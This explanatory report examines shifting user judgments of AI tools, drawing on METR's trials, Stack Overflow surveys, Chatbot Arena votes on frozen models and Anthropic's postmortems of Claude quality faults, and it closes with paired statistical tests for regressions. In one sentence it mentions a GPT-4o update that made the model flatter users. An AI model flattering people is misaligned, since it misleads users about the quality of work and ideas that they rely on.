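The refusals spoiled METR's measurement of speed, but they are useful evidence of preferences. Developers gave up paid work to avoid coding without AI, which is stronger evidence that they want it than ticking "very favourable" in a survey. In the first trial, sixteen developers had accepted tasks without AI. METR recruited a larger pool the second time and paid less, so part of the increase in refusals could come from different people responding to a worse offer. But these developers gave the lack of AI as their reason, so pay is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

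A refusal doesn't show why someone prefers to work with AI. They may be faster with it, or no faster but less tired at the end of the day. They may also be out of practice at working without it. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* (2025), 20% of respondents said they had become less confident in their own problem-solving. The Next Web raises the concern that developers have become dependent on AI before anyone has shown that it helps, and notes that the net effect could be negative if the tools create more bugs than they prevent. This could be true even for developers who sincerely prefer the tools.

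METR or another group could measure how strongly developers prefer working with AI by varying the pay for tasks done without it. The preference would be mild if a 10% bonus brought most developers back, and strong if double pay did not. Making the same offers to the same people a year later would show whether the preference had grown, regardless of whether AI saved them any time.

### Four years of Stack Overflow surveys

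Stack Overflow first asked developers about AI tools in 2023. Its surveys are a repeated cross-section, with a new group of volunteers each year. The table combines figures from Stack Overflow's *2024 Developer Survey* (2024), the 2025 edition and *Developer Survey 2026* (2026). The 2023 results for use and attitude also come from the 2024 survey. The 2023 trust figure comes from TechRepublic's *Stack Overflow's 2023 Developer Survey* (2023), and the 2026 figure for use comes from Ardan Labs' *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026).

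| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI tools | 44% | 62% | 79% | 83% |
| View them favourably | 77% | 72% | 60% | 62% |
| Trust their accuracy | 42% | 43% | 33% | New question |

Between 2024 and 2025, use rose by 17 points while trust fell by 10, and the share who distrusted the tools' accuracy went from 30% to 46%. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) describes novelty giving way to more practical judgment as people run into wrong or confusing answers. However, Stack Overflow seems to have put the trust question only to users of AI tools in 2024 and to nearly all respondents in 2025, including people who avoid AI, perhaps because they distrust it. In 2024 there were 37,302 answers about trust, close to the roughly 37,600 respondents who used AI tools. In 2025 there were 33,244, almost as many as the 33,662 people who answered the question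 about use.

The published figures put a limit on how much this matters. In 2025, 78.5% of respondents used AI tools and 32.7% trusted their accuracy. If no non-user trusted them, trust among users was

32.7% / 78.5% ≈ 42%

That is one point below the 2024 figure. If every non-user distrusted the tools, distrust among users was (45.7% − 21.5%) / 78.5% ≈ 31%, also one point from the 2024 figure. Under these extreme assumptions, the change in who answered could account for almost the entire shift, but they are unlikely to hold because about a quarter of the non-users planned to start using AI soon and presumably did not all distrust it. If one non-user in ten trusted the tools and seven in ten distrusted them, trust among users would be 39%, a fall of four points, and distrust would also be 39%, a rise of nine. Users probably became somewhat more suspicious, but by less than the headline figures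 suggest.

The fall in favourable views has the same problem. The number of answers in 2024 matches the number of current users plus people who planned to become users, whereas nearly everyone answered in 2025. If nobody outside that group had a favourable view in 2025, about 71% of the group did, compared with 72% in 2024.

Respondents were asked how well AI tools handle complex tasks, and in 2025 they could answer that they didn't use AI for such tasks or didn't know. Among the rest, 36% thought the tools handled complex tasks well, the same share as in 2024, while the share who thought they handled them badly rose from 43% to 48%. This also suggests that opinions of the tools became modestly less favorable.

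Stack Overflow reports that 87% of respondents to its 2026 survey had some trust in AI's output, a "huge increase" from 31% the year before, although its 2025 edition gave 33%. The two years' figures come from different questions. Respondents rated how much they trusted the accuracy of the output in 2025, but in 2026 they chose the circumstances in which they trusted it, and 48% picked "when I can easily verify the output". A developer who checks everything because the tools often make mistakes could have answered "somewhat distrust" in 2025 and been counted in the 87% in 2026 without changing their mind.

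The question about use changed too. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that Stack Overflow asked about tools in the "development process" until 2025, then about tools or agents "in your role at work". The respondents are also not a random sample, because Stack Overflow recruits them mainly through its own website, blog and email list. Their number fell from about 90,000 in 2023 to 65,000 in 2024, 49,000 in 2025 and 30,903 in 2026. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 64% reported visiting the site less for simpler questions. Developers who have moved most of their questions to AI may be the least likely to see the survey. If so, it understates both use and trust. Attrition would then bias the surveys in the opposite direction from the logs, which lose the people who gave up on AI.

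Changes to the survey questions also make it hard to track frustrations from year to year. In 2025, the most common frustration was "AI solutions that are almost right, but not quite", reported by 66% of respondents. The second was the extra time needed to debug AI-written code, at 45%. The 2024 survey had asked instead about the difficulties facing a respondent's company or team, and 66% chose lack of trust in the output while 63% chose the tools' lack of context about the team's code. The matching 66% figures are a coincidence and don't show that the main complaint stayed equally common.

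### Can developers use AI more and trust it less?

Even if trust fell less than it appeared to, most developers in 2025 used AI tools, while only a third trusted the tools' accuracy. A tool that is often wrong can still be worth using if its mistakes are easy to catch.

Suppose a task takes an hour by hand. Getting an AI draft and checking it takes 15 minutes, and the draft is right half the time. When it's wrong, the developer throws it away and does the work by hand. The average time per task is

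15 + 0.5 × 60 = 45 minutes

The developer saves 15 minutes per task even though half of the tool's drafts are wrong. Now suppose the wrong drafts are almost right, and the developer spends 30 minutes trying to repair each one before giving up and doing the task by hand. The average becomes 15 + 0.5 × (30 + 60) = 60 minutes, the same as working without the tool. If only 40% of drafts are right, the average is 69 minutes, or 15% longer. This may be why developers complain so much about answers that are nearly correct. It could also help explain why METR's participants lost time while feeling that they were saving it, if they remembered the quick successes more easily than the repairs.

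A developer who has learned this would use AI often, keep it to work that is easy to check, and abandon a bad draft early. Some of the 2026 answers to Stack Overflow's survey fit that description. Of developers working with AI, 67% used it to write code in areas they already knew, where they can spot mistakes, and only 20% used it to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems, where a mistake can reach customers. Claude Code's experienced users may be doing something similar when they let the agent run more freely but interrupt it more often.

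Users can also come to trust the tools less because they delegate more, even if the tools haven't gotten worse. A person who used to ask for single lines of code and now asks for whole features may report more mistakes even from a better model. In 2025, 31% of respondents used agents. In a smaller Stack Overflow survey in April 2026, 59% did.

None of this shows that individual developers have learned where the tools fail. Employers may forbid AI on live systems regardless of what their staff think of it, and people who started using AI late may have been sceptical all along. In 2026, 71% of daily users viewed AI favourably, compared with 62% of all respondents, but people who like a tool will also use it more. Stack Overflow could settle much of this by surveying the same volunteers each year and asking which tasks they would hand to AI without checking the result. If they added some tasks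 to their lists and dropped others, they would be learning what the tools can do, which a single question about trust can't show.

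## Chatbot Arena: harsher votes on unchanged models

Stack Overflow's surveys can't show whether developers became harder to please, because the tools they judged kept changing. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by studying votes on unchanged models in Chatbot Arena, a free public website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. From May 2023 to August 2024, voters became steadily more likely to reject both answers, even when the same two models had written them.

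### Four buttons and over a hundred frozen models

A visitor to Arena types any request and gets two answers side by side, labelled "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation before voting. Two of the four buttons name a winner ("A is better" and "B is better"), one declares a tie, and the last, "both are bad", rejects both answers. The site hides the models' names until after the vote so that their reputations don't influence it. LMSYS, the research organisation that ran the site, used the votes to rank models on a public leaderboard. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain that they ask for comparisons because it is difficult to get so many different people to follow one grading scale.

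LMSYS published a log of about 1.8 million votes. Chen and colleagues kept the 1,260,967 in which both models were frozen. They counted a model as frozen if its vendor offered it as a fixed version under a dated name, such as gpt-4-0613, or if its developer had published its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, as a single release. They excluded names such as gemini-pro that could refer to different models over time. This left 106 models in 2,231 pairs.

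### When a voter rejects both answers

Chen and colleagues describe each vote with a simple model. The voter perceives the two answers as having qualities q_a and q_b, and has an acceptance threshold r. The voter clicks "both are bad" when

max(q_a, q_b) < r

which means that even the better answer falls short. Otherwise, if the voter picks a winner, it is the answer with the higher perceived quality.

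Suppose answer A has a quality of 60 and answer B has a quality of 50. If the voter's threshold for a good enough answer is 55, they click "A is better". If the threshold rises to 65, they click "both are bad", even though A is still better and neither answer has changed.

The same switch can happen with the threshold still at 55. The voter might read more closely, notice a mistake in answer A and rate it 52. Or the answer might actually be worse, because the request was harder or the company was running the model with different settings. Chen and colleagues call voters "pickier" if they have a higher threshold or read more closely. They spend much of their analysis trying to rule out worse answers as the cause.

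The formula assumes that people reject both answers whenever neither is good enough, but voters who find both poor can still choose the better one. Chiang and colleagues also describe "tie" and "both are bad" as options for people who are unsure. Part of any trend could therefore come from voters changing how they use the buttons. Chen and colleagues suggest that platforms ask separately which answer is better and whether it is acceptable.

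### The same pairs, month after month

Arena's overall averages are a poor guide to voters' standards because LMSYS kept adding stronger models and changing how often each pair of models appeared. Chen and colleagues therefore used a statistical model that gives each pair its own baseline and estimates how much votes on that pair change from month to month. The share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, compared with an average share of 17.1%. The margin of error, which allows for events that could affect every vote in a given week, is about 0.35 points either way.

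Fourteen pairs of models collected 50 or more votes in each of two periods, one from May to October 2023 and the other from February to August 2024. For every one of these pairs, voters rejected both answers more often in the later period, and the overall share of such votes went from 15.5% to 23.3%. One pair was gpt-4-0613 and claude-2.0, both among the strongest models available in 2023. This comparison doesn't depend on the statistical model, but the fourteen results aren't independent, because the pairs share some models and cover the same months.

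Most pairs did not last that long. A typical vote went to a pair that was on the site for only about two months, and 92% of the votes were cast in 2024. The long-term trend therefore comes from linking many short, overlapping histories, so its direction is more certain than its speed. Among the few pairs judged over at least six months, the rise was 1.10 points a month. In the month-by-month estimates, the rise from May 2023 to August 2024 was 17.8 points, or about 1.2 points a month. Chen and colleagues also give an annual rate of about 21 points, which multiplies the 1.71 figure by twelve and mostly reflects 2024.

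This trend doesn't show in the site's overall figures. "Both are bad" made up 19.4% of all votes in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024. Over that period the models improved greatly. One drawn at random from the August 2024 votes would be expected to score about 78% against one from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. Better models reduced rejections about as much as harsher voting increased them. On Copilot, by contrast, changes in who was using the product had made users appear to change more than they did.

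### Which answer is better, and whether either is good enough

A voter who chooses "A is better" is comparing two answers on the screen, while a voter who chooses "Both are bad" is comparing them with a standard held in mind. Psychologists have long found that relative judgments like the first are more stable than absolute judgments like the second, and Chen and colleagues expected the same on Arena.

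The extra "both are bad" votes replaced votes that picked a winner, while the share of ties barely changed. When voters did pick a winner, they chose the higher-rated model about two thirds of the time. That share showed no trend over the seven and a half months of 2024 in the log. It could have moved by at most about 1.9 points in either direction, while the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points.

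The threshold model does not guarantee that the stronger model's share stays flat. Suppose 60 of 100 votes on a pair go to the stronger model and 30 to the weaker one, and stricter voters reject both answers in 12 of those 90 cases. If the stronger model loses eight votes and the weaker one four, the stronger model keeps its two-thirds share (52 of 78). But if the weaker model had mostly been winning on requests that both handled badly, it might lose eight and the stronger model four, which would raise the stronger model's share to 72% (56 of 78). The flat share is also evidence against voters having become careless, since careless votes would have pushed it toward 50%.

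The ranking was less steady in 2023. The stronger model's share fell in the first months, at one point reaching 9.4 points below its May level, and from December it stayed 4 to 6 points below. Those months had few votes and a small set of early models, so the drop may not mean much, but the evidence for a stable ranking comes from 2024. The share also combines many pairs of models, so opposite changes in different pairs could cancel out.

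Even if voters' relative judgments don't change, the gap between two models' ratings can. Chen and colleagues count both a tie and a "both are bad" vote as half a win for each model when they calculate ratings. Suppose the stronger model wins two thirds of the votes that pick a winner, and such votes fall from 64% to 50% of the total. Its score goes from

0.64 × 2/3 + 0.36 × 1/2 ≈ 0.61

to

0.50 × 2/3 + 0.50 × 1/2 ≈ 0.58

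On Arena's Elo scale, the gap between the models shrinks from about 75 points to about 58. Someone comparing ratings calculated this way in two years could conclude that the weaker model was catching up. This doesn't undermine the finding of a stable ranking, because Chen and colleagues got nearly the same ratings when they left out all ties and "both are bad" votes.

### Harder requests, altered models or a different website

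Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis on narrower sets of votes to look for causes other than the voters. The table shows some of the results.

| Votes compared | Monthly rise in "both are bad" |
|---|---|
| All frozen pairs | 1.71 points |
| Adjusted for language, code, maths and difficulty | 1.63 |
| Easy English requests with a single reply | 1.30 |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic models only | 1.41 |
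| Models with stable answer length only | 1.16 |
| Within periods between any two changes to the voting page | 1.03 |
| Final week of the log removed | 1.56 |

Harder requests do not seem to explain the trend. LMSYS had one language model label every request for difficulty using the same written criteria, so "complex" means the same thing in both years. However, the log doesn't contain the text of the requests, and its recorded features explain only about 2% of the variation in votes on the same pair. Chen and colleagues calculated how much unrecorded features could matter if they were as closely tied to the trend as the recorded ones. If a complete description of each request and conversation could explain 10% of the variation, the monthly rise would shrink to 0.98 points. To remove the rise, it would have to explain 23%. That seems unlikely because much of the variation comes from differences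 between voters, but confirming it would require the text. Among requests that many people had sent, the rise was 1.61 points, but there were so few votes that the true figure could be zero.

A company can also keep a model's version fixed while changing its hidden instructions or its limit on answer length. Such changes often affect how much the model writes, which the log records. Only eight of the 40 frozen models that Chen and colleagues checked had stable answer lengths. Answers from gpt-4-0613 grew by 0.1% a month, but those from gpt-4-0125-preview shrank by 4.0% and those from llama-3-70b-instruct grew by 5.9%. This doesn't prove that anyone altered the models, because people may have asked them for different things. Still, the most reliable estimate is probably the smaller rise of 1.16 points among the stable models, although it is based on only 42,103 votes.

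LMSYS changed the code of the voting page 56 times, including eleven major changes. The share of "both are bad" votes changed by an average of 1.6 points, up or down, at the major changes, and by the same amount at 36 ordinary comparison dates. Each change is dated by when programmers recorded it, which may differ from when visitors saw it. On 7 August 2024, daily traffic rose by almost a third and the share of "both are bad" votes rose sharply. This rise remains unexplained, so Chen and colleagues also report the trend without the final week.

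The rise appears in all 28 versions of the analysis, ranging from 0.97 to 2.61 points a month. These checks make it likely that voters became harsher, but perhaps by closer to one point a month than two.

### The same voters and the newcomers

The trend could still arise if strict newcomers were replacing lenient early voters. To test this, Chen and colleagues followed 24,508 voters who had been active for at least a month. Within individual voters, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 points a month. When they compared votes by the same person on the same pair more than a month apart, the rise was 2.30 points, but this estimate is much less precise because such repeats are rare.

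Later newcomers were also stricter than earlier ones. Among voters' first recorded votes on the same pairs, the chance of a "both are bad" vote rose by 1.25 percentage points with each later month of arrival. By August 2024, a first vote was 11.6 points more likely to be "both are bad" than in May 2023.

The effects of date, arrival date and tenure can't be separated here either. Following the same voters gives the combined effect of date and tenure, 1.90 points a month. First votes all have a tenure of zero, so comparing them gives the combined effect of date and arrival date, 1.25 points a month. Everyone may have become stricter by 1.25 points a month, with experience on Arena adding another 0.65. Or the date may have had no effect, while experience added 1.90 points a month and each month's newcomers arrived 1.25 points stricter than the previous month's.

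After adjusting for the number of votes each person had already cast, Chen and colleagues still found a rise within voters of 1.50 points a month. Practice at voting therefore seems to explain only a small part of the rise, which makes the first possibility more plausible. If better AI was raising standards generally, we would expect it to affect everyone at once. But an undetected change in the website or in people's requests would produce the same pattern, so this evidence depends on the earlier checks.

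It also depends on identifying voters correctly. As in WildChat, the log identifies them only by a code based on their network address, so a long-standing voter whose address changes counts as a newcomer. If a stricter colleague takes over a shared office connection, the change looks like one person becoming stricter. Arena's voters are also volunteers with an interest in comparing AI models, so the general public's standards may have risen more slowly.

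### Where standards come from

Chen and colleagues consider two theories of how people form their standards. One is expectation-confirmation theory, which Oliver (1980) set out in *A Cognitive Model of the Antecedents and Consequences of Satisfaction Decisions*. In this theory, buyers' satisfaction depends on what they expected of a product and on whether it did better or worse than that. Bhattacherjee (2001), in *Understanding Information Systems Continuance*, applied the theory to software by surveying users of online banking, whose satisfaction depended partly on whether using the system had confirmed their expectations. If the theory applies to chatbots, people become dissatisfied with a chatbot when it falls short of what they have come to expect from that chatbot.

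Adaptation-level theory instead holds that people judge each new thing against a weighted average of everything of the same kind they have experienced. The psychologist Harry Helson developed the theory from an idea about colour vision, as Edwards (2018) recounts in *Harry Helson's Adaptation-Level Theory, Happiness Treadmills, and Behavioral Economics*. Someone who has seen answers of quality 40, 50 and 60, and weights them equally, has an average of 50 and finds an answer of quality 55 fairly good. If they then see an answer of quality 90, their average rises to 60 and an answer of quality 55 seems poor.

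People's judgments also depend on experience from before the task. *Contextual effects in salary satisfaction* (Birnbaum and Rouvere, 2023) describes a study that asked people at what age an adult is neither young nor old. The average answer was 36 among children of about ten, 41 among college students and 49 among people in their seventies. Similarly, newcomers to Arena could be strict from their first vote if they had already used better chatbots elsewhere.

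The Arena results fit adaptation-level theory better than the narrow form of expectation-confirmation theory. Voters did not know which model they were judging, so they could hardly have been comparing it with their expectations of that model. But the two theories overlap. In *Standards of Comparison Used by Consumers in Assessing Satisfaction/Dissatisfaction* (1985), Werbel pointed out that Oliver had cited Helson in support of expectation-confirmation theory, even though Helson's standard is closer to experience with a whole class of products than to expectations of one brand. Cadotte, Woodruff and Jenkins had already proposed replacing expectations with standards based on experience in *Modeling Consumer Satisfaction Processes Using Experience-Based Norms* (1983). A broader version of expectation-confirmation theory, in which good chatbots lead people to expect more from every chatbot,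 also predicts the Arena results.

People can also form expectations without using a product. *Expectation Confirmation Theory*, a review from Newcastle University, lists advertising and the mass media among the sources of expectations. Someone who had only read about GPT-4 could have come to Arena with a higher standard than a visitor from the year before. The log does not record what voters had used or read elsewhere, so researchers can't use it to separate the effects of experience and publicity.

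A simple average may also be the wrong way to describe people's standards. Birnbaum and Rouvere asked people how satisfied they would be with different salaries, and varied what others earned for the same work. The answers depended on how a salary ranked among the others and on where it fell between the lowest and highest, which the average doesn't capture. If people judge chatbots the same way, one outstanding model could make all the others seem worse, even to people who rarely use it. This can't be tested with Arena's votes because the quality of its models rose almost in a straight line over time, so its effect can't be separated from that of anything else that grew steadily.

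Because the site chose which models each voter saw, Chen and colleagues could test whether people voted more harshly just after seeing a strong model. They found that people did not. This result is consistent with a standard that people build up slowly from many experiences, but also with one that has nothing to do with the models they see on Arena.

### A higher threshold or a closer reading

The votes also can't show whether people demanded better answers or noticed more faults in the same ones. Users who have learned to check quotations and sources may reject answers for errors they used to miss, which the developer should correct. But if users' standards have risen, they may reject accurate answers for being shallow, and correcting errors won't be enough.

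Chen and colleagues propose that a developer plant the same few errors in a fixed set of answers each year, then ask people to mark any errors and say whether each answer is acceptable. If people found more of the errors than before, that would suggest they were reading more closely. If they found no more errors but accepted fewer answers, their standards had probably risen. Chen and colleagues also suggest testing directly whether experience with better AI makes people stricter, by having people use either a stronger or a weaker AI system and then rate the same saved answers.

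### Correcting for the drift with frozen models

A developer can correct for harsher judging without knowing its cause, as long as it affects all models about equally. Chen and colleagues tested this on 18 frozen models that each had at least 10,000 votes over four months or more. Without the correction, 17 of them appeared to be getting worse. For each model, the researchers estimated how "both are bad" votes changed from month to month in pairs that did not include it, then subtracted those changes from the model's own results. If a model's rejections rose by 7 points and the other pairs' by 6, 1 point would remain. The correction reduced the average rise across the 18 models from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month, or by about 86%. Three models still had a clear rise, and one had a clear fall.

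A company could do the same by occasionally showing users answers from an old, fixed model without identifying it. If the rejection rates for the current assistant and the old model both rise by 6 points between January and July, the assistant probably hasn't got worse. If the assistant's rate rises by 12 points and the old model's by 6, the company should look for a fault. Users' complaints are sometimes right, as they were about Claude in 2025, and comparing the assistant with an old model makes such cases easier to recognise.

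The correction removes the effect of anything that affects all the models, so its success shows that the 17 models were not deteriorating separately. Harsher voting could explain the shared change, but so could harder requests. Saved requests and answers would be a stricter reference than a frozen model, because a model still has to answer new requests. They would also remain available after a vendor retired the model that wrote the answers.

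Chen and colleagues recommend reporting both the corrected score, which shows how the system has changed, and the original, which shows how satisfied people are now. The original still matters because people may come to rely on an assistant for more demanding work. If an answer then no longer meets their needs, their dissatisfaction is real even though the answer hasn't changed.

### Mixing labels from different years

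Some developers train models on labels that mark individual answers as acceptable or unacceptable, and the Arena results suggest that these labels depend on when people gave them. If the threshold for an acceptable answer rises from 55 to 65 between 2023 and 2024, an answer of quality 60 is acceptable in the first year and unacceptable in the second. A model trained on both sets of labels then gets contradictory information about equally good answers. If the 2023 labels mostly cover an old system's answers and the 2024 labels a new one's, the model could also learn to favor the old system's style just because the people judging it were more lenient.

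Choices between two answers are less vulnerable because the same person judges both at the same time and the standard reward model uses only the difference between their scores. People's preferences can still change, for example toward shorter replies. Arena's flat ranking in 2024 suggests that this did not greatly affect which models won, but it doesn't rule out changes on particular kinds of request.

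Developers who have labels from several years could ask current judges to relabel a sample of the old answers. Individual judges are inconsistent from day to day, so developers should look at how the overall share of accepted answers changes. If that share falls from 80% to 70%, the old labels are too lenient by current standards. Developers who want to satisfy today's users should then give the newer labels more weight. To track progress since 2023, they need to apply a single standard to every year.

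The log ends in August 2024, so we don't know how quickly labels go out of date now. People have since become used to far more capable systems, and their standards may have kept rising or levelled off. Later votes could show which happened, if enough of the older models stayed on the site to serve as references. Arena continued under the name LMArena and had collected over 3 million votes by the time of Singh, Nan and colleagues' *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025).

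## Claude's quality faults: user complaints that proved right

Users complained twice between August 2025 and April 2026 that Claude had got worse, and both times Anthropic found faults it had caused. Users' rising standards may have added to the complaints, but they don't explain problems such as Thai characters in the middle of an English answer. Anthropic later published the dates and causes of six faults and explained why it had missed them.

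### Three bugs at once, August–September 2025

In early August 2025, some users began reporting worse answers from Claude. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the company could not at first tell these reports from normal variation in feedback, and it did not open an investigation until late August. It then found three bugs that had overlapped in time.

The first fault began on 5 August, when Anthropic accidentally sent some ordinary requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers it was preparing for much longer conversations. This initially affected 0.8% of that model's requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread work across its servers sent many more requests to the wrong servers, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

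Even a rare fault can reach many people. If each request had a separate 0.8% chance of going astray, someone who sent 45 requests would have a chance of

1 − 0.992^45 ≈ 30%

of meeting the fault at least once. In practice the chances were not separate, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first. Some people therefore got a whole run of poor answers while others had no trouble, and their reports contradicted each other. The fault barely reached customers who used Claude through Amazon, where it peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, or through Google, where it stayed below 0.0004%.

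The second bug came from a configuration error on 25 August. It made Claude likely to produce tokens (the word fragments a model writes one at a time) that didn't fit the context. Some users saw Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English questions, and programmers got code with obvious syntax errors. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

The third bug affected how Claude chose each token. A model calculates a probability for every possible next token and picks from the likely ones. New code deployed on 25 and 26 August exposed an older bug in a compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for a chip. This bug sometimes removed the most likely token before Claude could pick it. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding the bug, but Anthropic had removed the workaround because it believed the underlying problem was solved. The same prompt could work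 on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in two other models, but could not reproduce it in Sonnet 4.

Anthropic's public status page *Model output quality* (2025) declared the incident over on 17 September, six weeks after the first bug appeared. Anthropic has not published what share of traffic the second and third bugs affected.

These findings don't confirm every complaint. Until 25 August only the first bug was active, and it affected about 1% of Sonnet 4 requests, so some early complainants were probably reacting to ordinary bad answers. The surge of complaints on 29 August is better evidence, because it coincided with a change users didn't know about.

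### Three changes to Claude Code, March–April 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the second episode to three changes in Claude Code and two related products, not to the servers. Developers who connected to the same models directly were unaffected.

| Change | In effect (2026) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March–7 April | Claude Code seemed less intelligent |
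| Earlier reasoning deleted from resumed sessions | 26 March–10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool |
| Instruction to write less | 16–20 April | Worse code |

Anthropic deliberately lowered Claude's default reasoning effort from high to medium. At high effort, Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared frozen, and in internal tests medium effort was much faster for most tasks and only slightly less capable. Anthropic explained the change inside the product and, when users complained, made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on medium. From their settings alone, it would have seemed that they preferred it. Anthropic gave more weight to the users who said they wanted high effort by default and would lower it themselves for simple tasks, and it reversed the change. A year earlier, OpenAI had also reversed an update that made GPT-4o flatter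 users.

Many people who stayed on medium may not have connected the worse answers with the setting, but others may have liked the extra speed. An A/B test of the two defaults could have shown how often users abandoned or redid their work under each.

The second change was meant to save money and time. When someone returned to a session after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete Claude's older reasoning once. Because of a bug, it deleted the reasoning again on every later turn, sometimes in the middle of a task, so Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic believes the bug also made people reach their usage limits sooner.

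The third change was an instruction for Claude to write no more than 25 words between actions and, for most tasks, no more than 100 in its final answer. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. Anthropic later ran a broader set of tests, removing the instructions one line at a time, and found that the line with these word limits lowered the score on one test by 3%.

Anthropic has not said what share of traffic each of the three changes affected, but their dates show that only the lower reasoning effort can explain complaints made before 26 March. The instruction to write less can't explain any made before 16 April.

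One user, Stella Laurenzo, had also measured the decline. InfoQ (2026) reports that she analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls (individual actions by the agent). She found that Claude had moved from researching a problem first to editing first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Anthropic's account doesn't verify every claim in her audit, but the symptoms it describes closely match those she found. Counts like these are much stronger evidence than an impression that Claude has got worse, because other people can check them and compare them with the dates of updates.

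### Why Anthropic's tests missed the faults

In 2025 Anthropic relied on benchmarks, spot checks and initial releases to small groups to catch faults in Claude. Claude often recovered from an isolated mistake, so the faults barely showed in its benchmark scores. Privacy rules also limited when engineers could read users' conversations, particularly ones that users had not submitted as feedback. These rules protected users but kept engineers from seeing many of the answers they needed to reproduce the bugs. Anthropic knew complaints were increasing online but didn't immediately connect the surge on 29 August with that day's server change, which had looked routine.

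In 2026 many of Anthropic's staff were using a different version of Claude Code from the public one. The deletion bug appeared only in sessions left idle, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. It passed human and automated code reviews, and engineers took more than a week to find the cause.

After the first episode, Anthropic developed more sensitive tests, promised to run them continuously on the servers that customers use, and began building tools to investigate complaints without exposing private conversations. Those measures mainly targeted server faults, but the next faults arose in the product built around the model. Anthropic then promised to have more staff use the public version, run a broad set of tests on every change to Claude Code's standing instructions, and release risky changes gradually.

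Both accounts come from Anthropic, the company responsible for the faults. It says that it never reduces quality because of demand, which outsiders cannot check directly. The accounts are still fairly credible as evidence that Anthropic's testing fell short, since the company had little to gain from making up bugs and saying that customers found them first.

### How people learn where a system fails

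People who use an AI system regularly learn where it tends to go wrong and check its work accordingly. An update can make that knowledge out of date even if the system improves on average. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose AI system predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. After a year, the doctor has learned that it is reliable for elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this and may now make wrong decisions about those patients.

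Bansal and colleagues borrowed the idea of compatibility from software engineering, where a new version is backward compatible if older programs still work with it. Their compatibility score is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. Suppose the old model is right on 80 of 100 tasks and the new one on 85, but only 68 of the original 80 are still right. The score is

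68 / 80 = 85%

The new model succeeds at 17 tasks that the old one failed, but fails at 12 that the old one could do. The update can hurt users who relied on the model for those 12 tasks, while other users lose nothing.

Bansal and colleagues tested whether such updates hurt people by paying online workers to play a game with an AI partner called Marvin. For each of 150 objects, Marvin suggested whether it was defective. Players earned 4 cents for accepting a correct suggestion and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could also ask for the correct answer to be computed, but earned nothing if they did. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so players who accepted everything would break even on average. To make money, they had to learn a hidden rule about when Marvin was wrong, for instance on blue squares.

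Halfway through, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. Players earned more after the update if it introduced no new kinds of error, but if it did, they earned less than they would have with the old Marvin, because they had to learn the rule again.

At the game's prices, the loss can be large. In the earlier example, someone who knows exactly which 80 tasks to accept earns 80 × 4 cents = $3.20 before the update. If they accept the same 80 tasks afterward, they earn 68 × 4 − 12 × 16 = 80 cents. Learning the new pattern perfectly would bring them $3.40, only 20 cents more than before the update. If mistakes cost nothing, they would still earn $2.72 by accepting the same tasks.

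The game can't show how long people take to adjust to a new chatbot, because real failures are less tidy than a rule about blue squares. But it does help explain why some of Claude's faults were so frustrating. Bansal and colleagues found that people learn an error rule more easily when it has few conditions and always applies. In 2025 the same prompt could succeed and then fail, so users had no rule to learn. The deletion bug of 2026 did follow a rule, and users who worked it out could have avoided the bug by starting a new session after a long break.

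An updated model is compatible with the old one if it still gets right what the old one got right, and developers rarely achieve this without aiming for it. When Bansal and colleagues retrained a simple model that predicts deaths in hospital, using 5,000 examples instead of 200, it became more accurate overall but kept only 40% of its earlier correct answers. They then changed the training to penalize errors on examples the old model had got right. A moderate penalty improved compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but pushing for very high compatibility could make the model less accurate. They tested this on small classifiers that choose between two answers. A chatbot developer would first have to decide what counts as still getting an answer right.

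### Finding small losses by pairing results

To check whether an update broke anything, developers usually run both versions on the same test and compare the average scores. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) show in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* that this discards useful information. Each average depends partly on how hard the chosen questions happen to be. Comparing the versions question by question removes much of that effect, because both answer the same questions.

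Their method adapts a test that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947. The developer sets aside every question that both versions got right or both got wrong. The remaining answers changed either from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If the update did no harm overall, each change is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The test calculates how often a fair coin would produce at least as many changes from right to wrong as the developer observed.

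Suppose the old version gets 5,000 of 10,000 questions right and the new one 4,920, a drop of 0.8 percentage points. If the developer treats the two averages as separate samples, the standard error of the difference (its typical chance variation) is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 10,000 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 10,000) ≈ 0.71 points

A drop of 0.8 points or more would then happen by chance about 13% of the time, which is unconvincing. Now suppose the developer looks at individual questions and finds that 540 went from right to wrong and 460 from wrong to right. The standard error is

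√(1,000 / 10,000²) ≈ 0.32 points

A fair coin gives 540 or more heads in 1,000 tosses only about 0.6% of the time. For the same data and the same drop, the paired comparison makes a real loss much easier to distinguish from chance.

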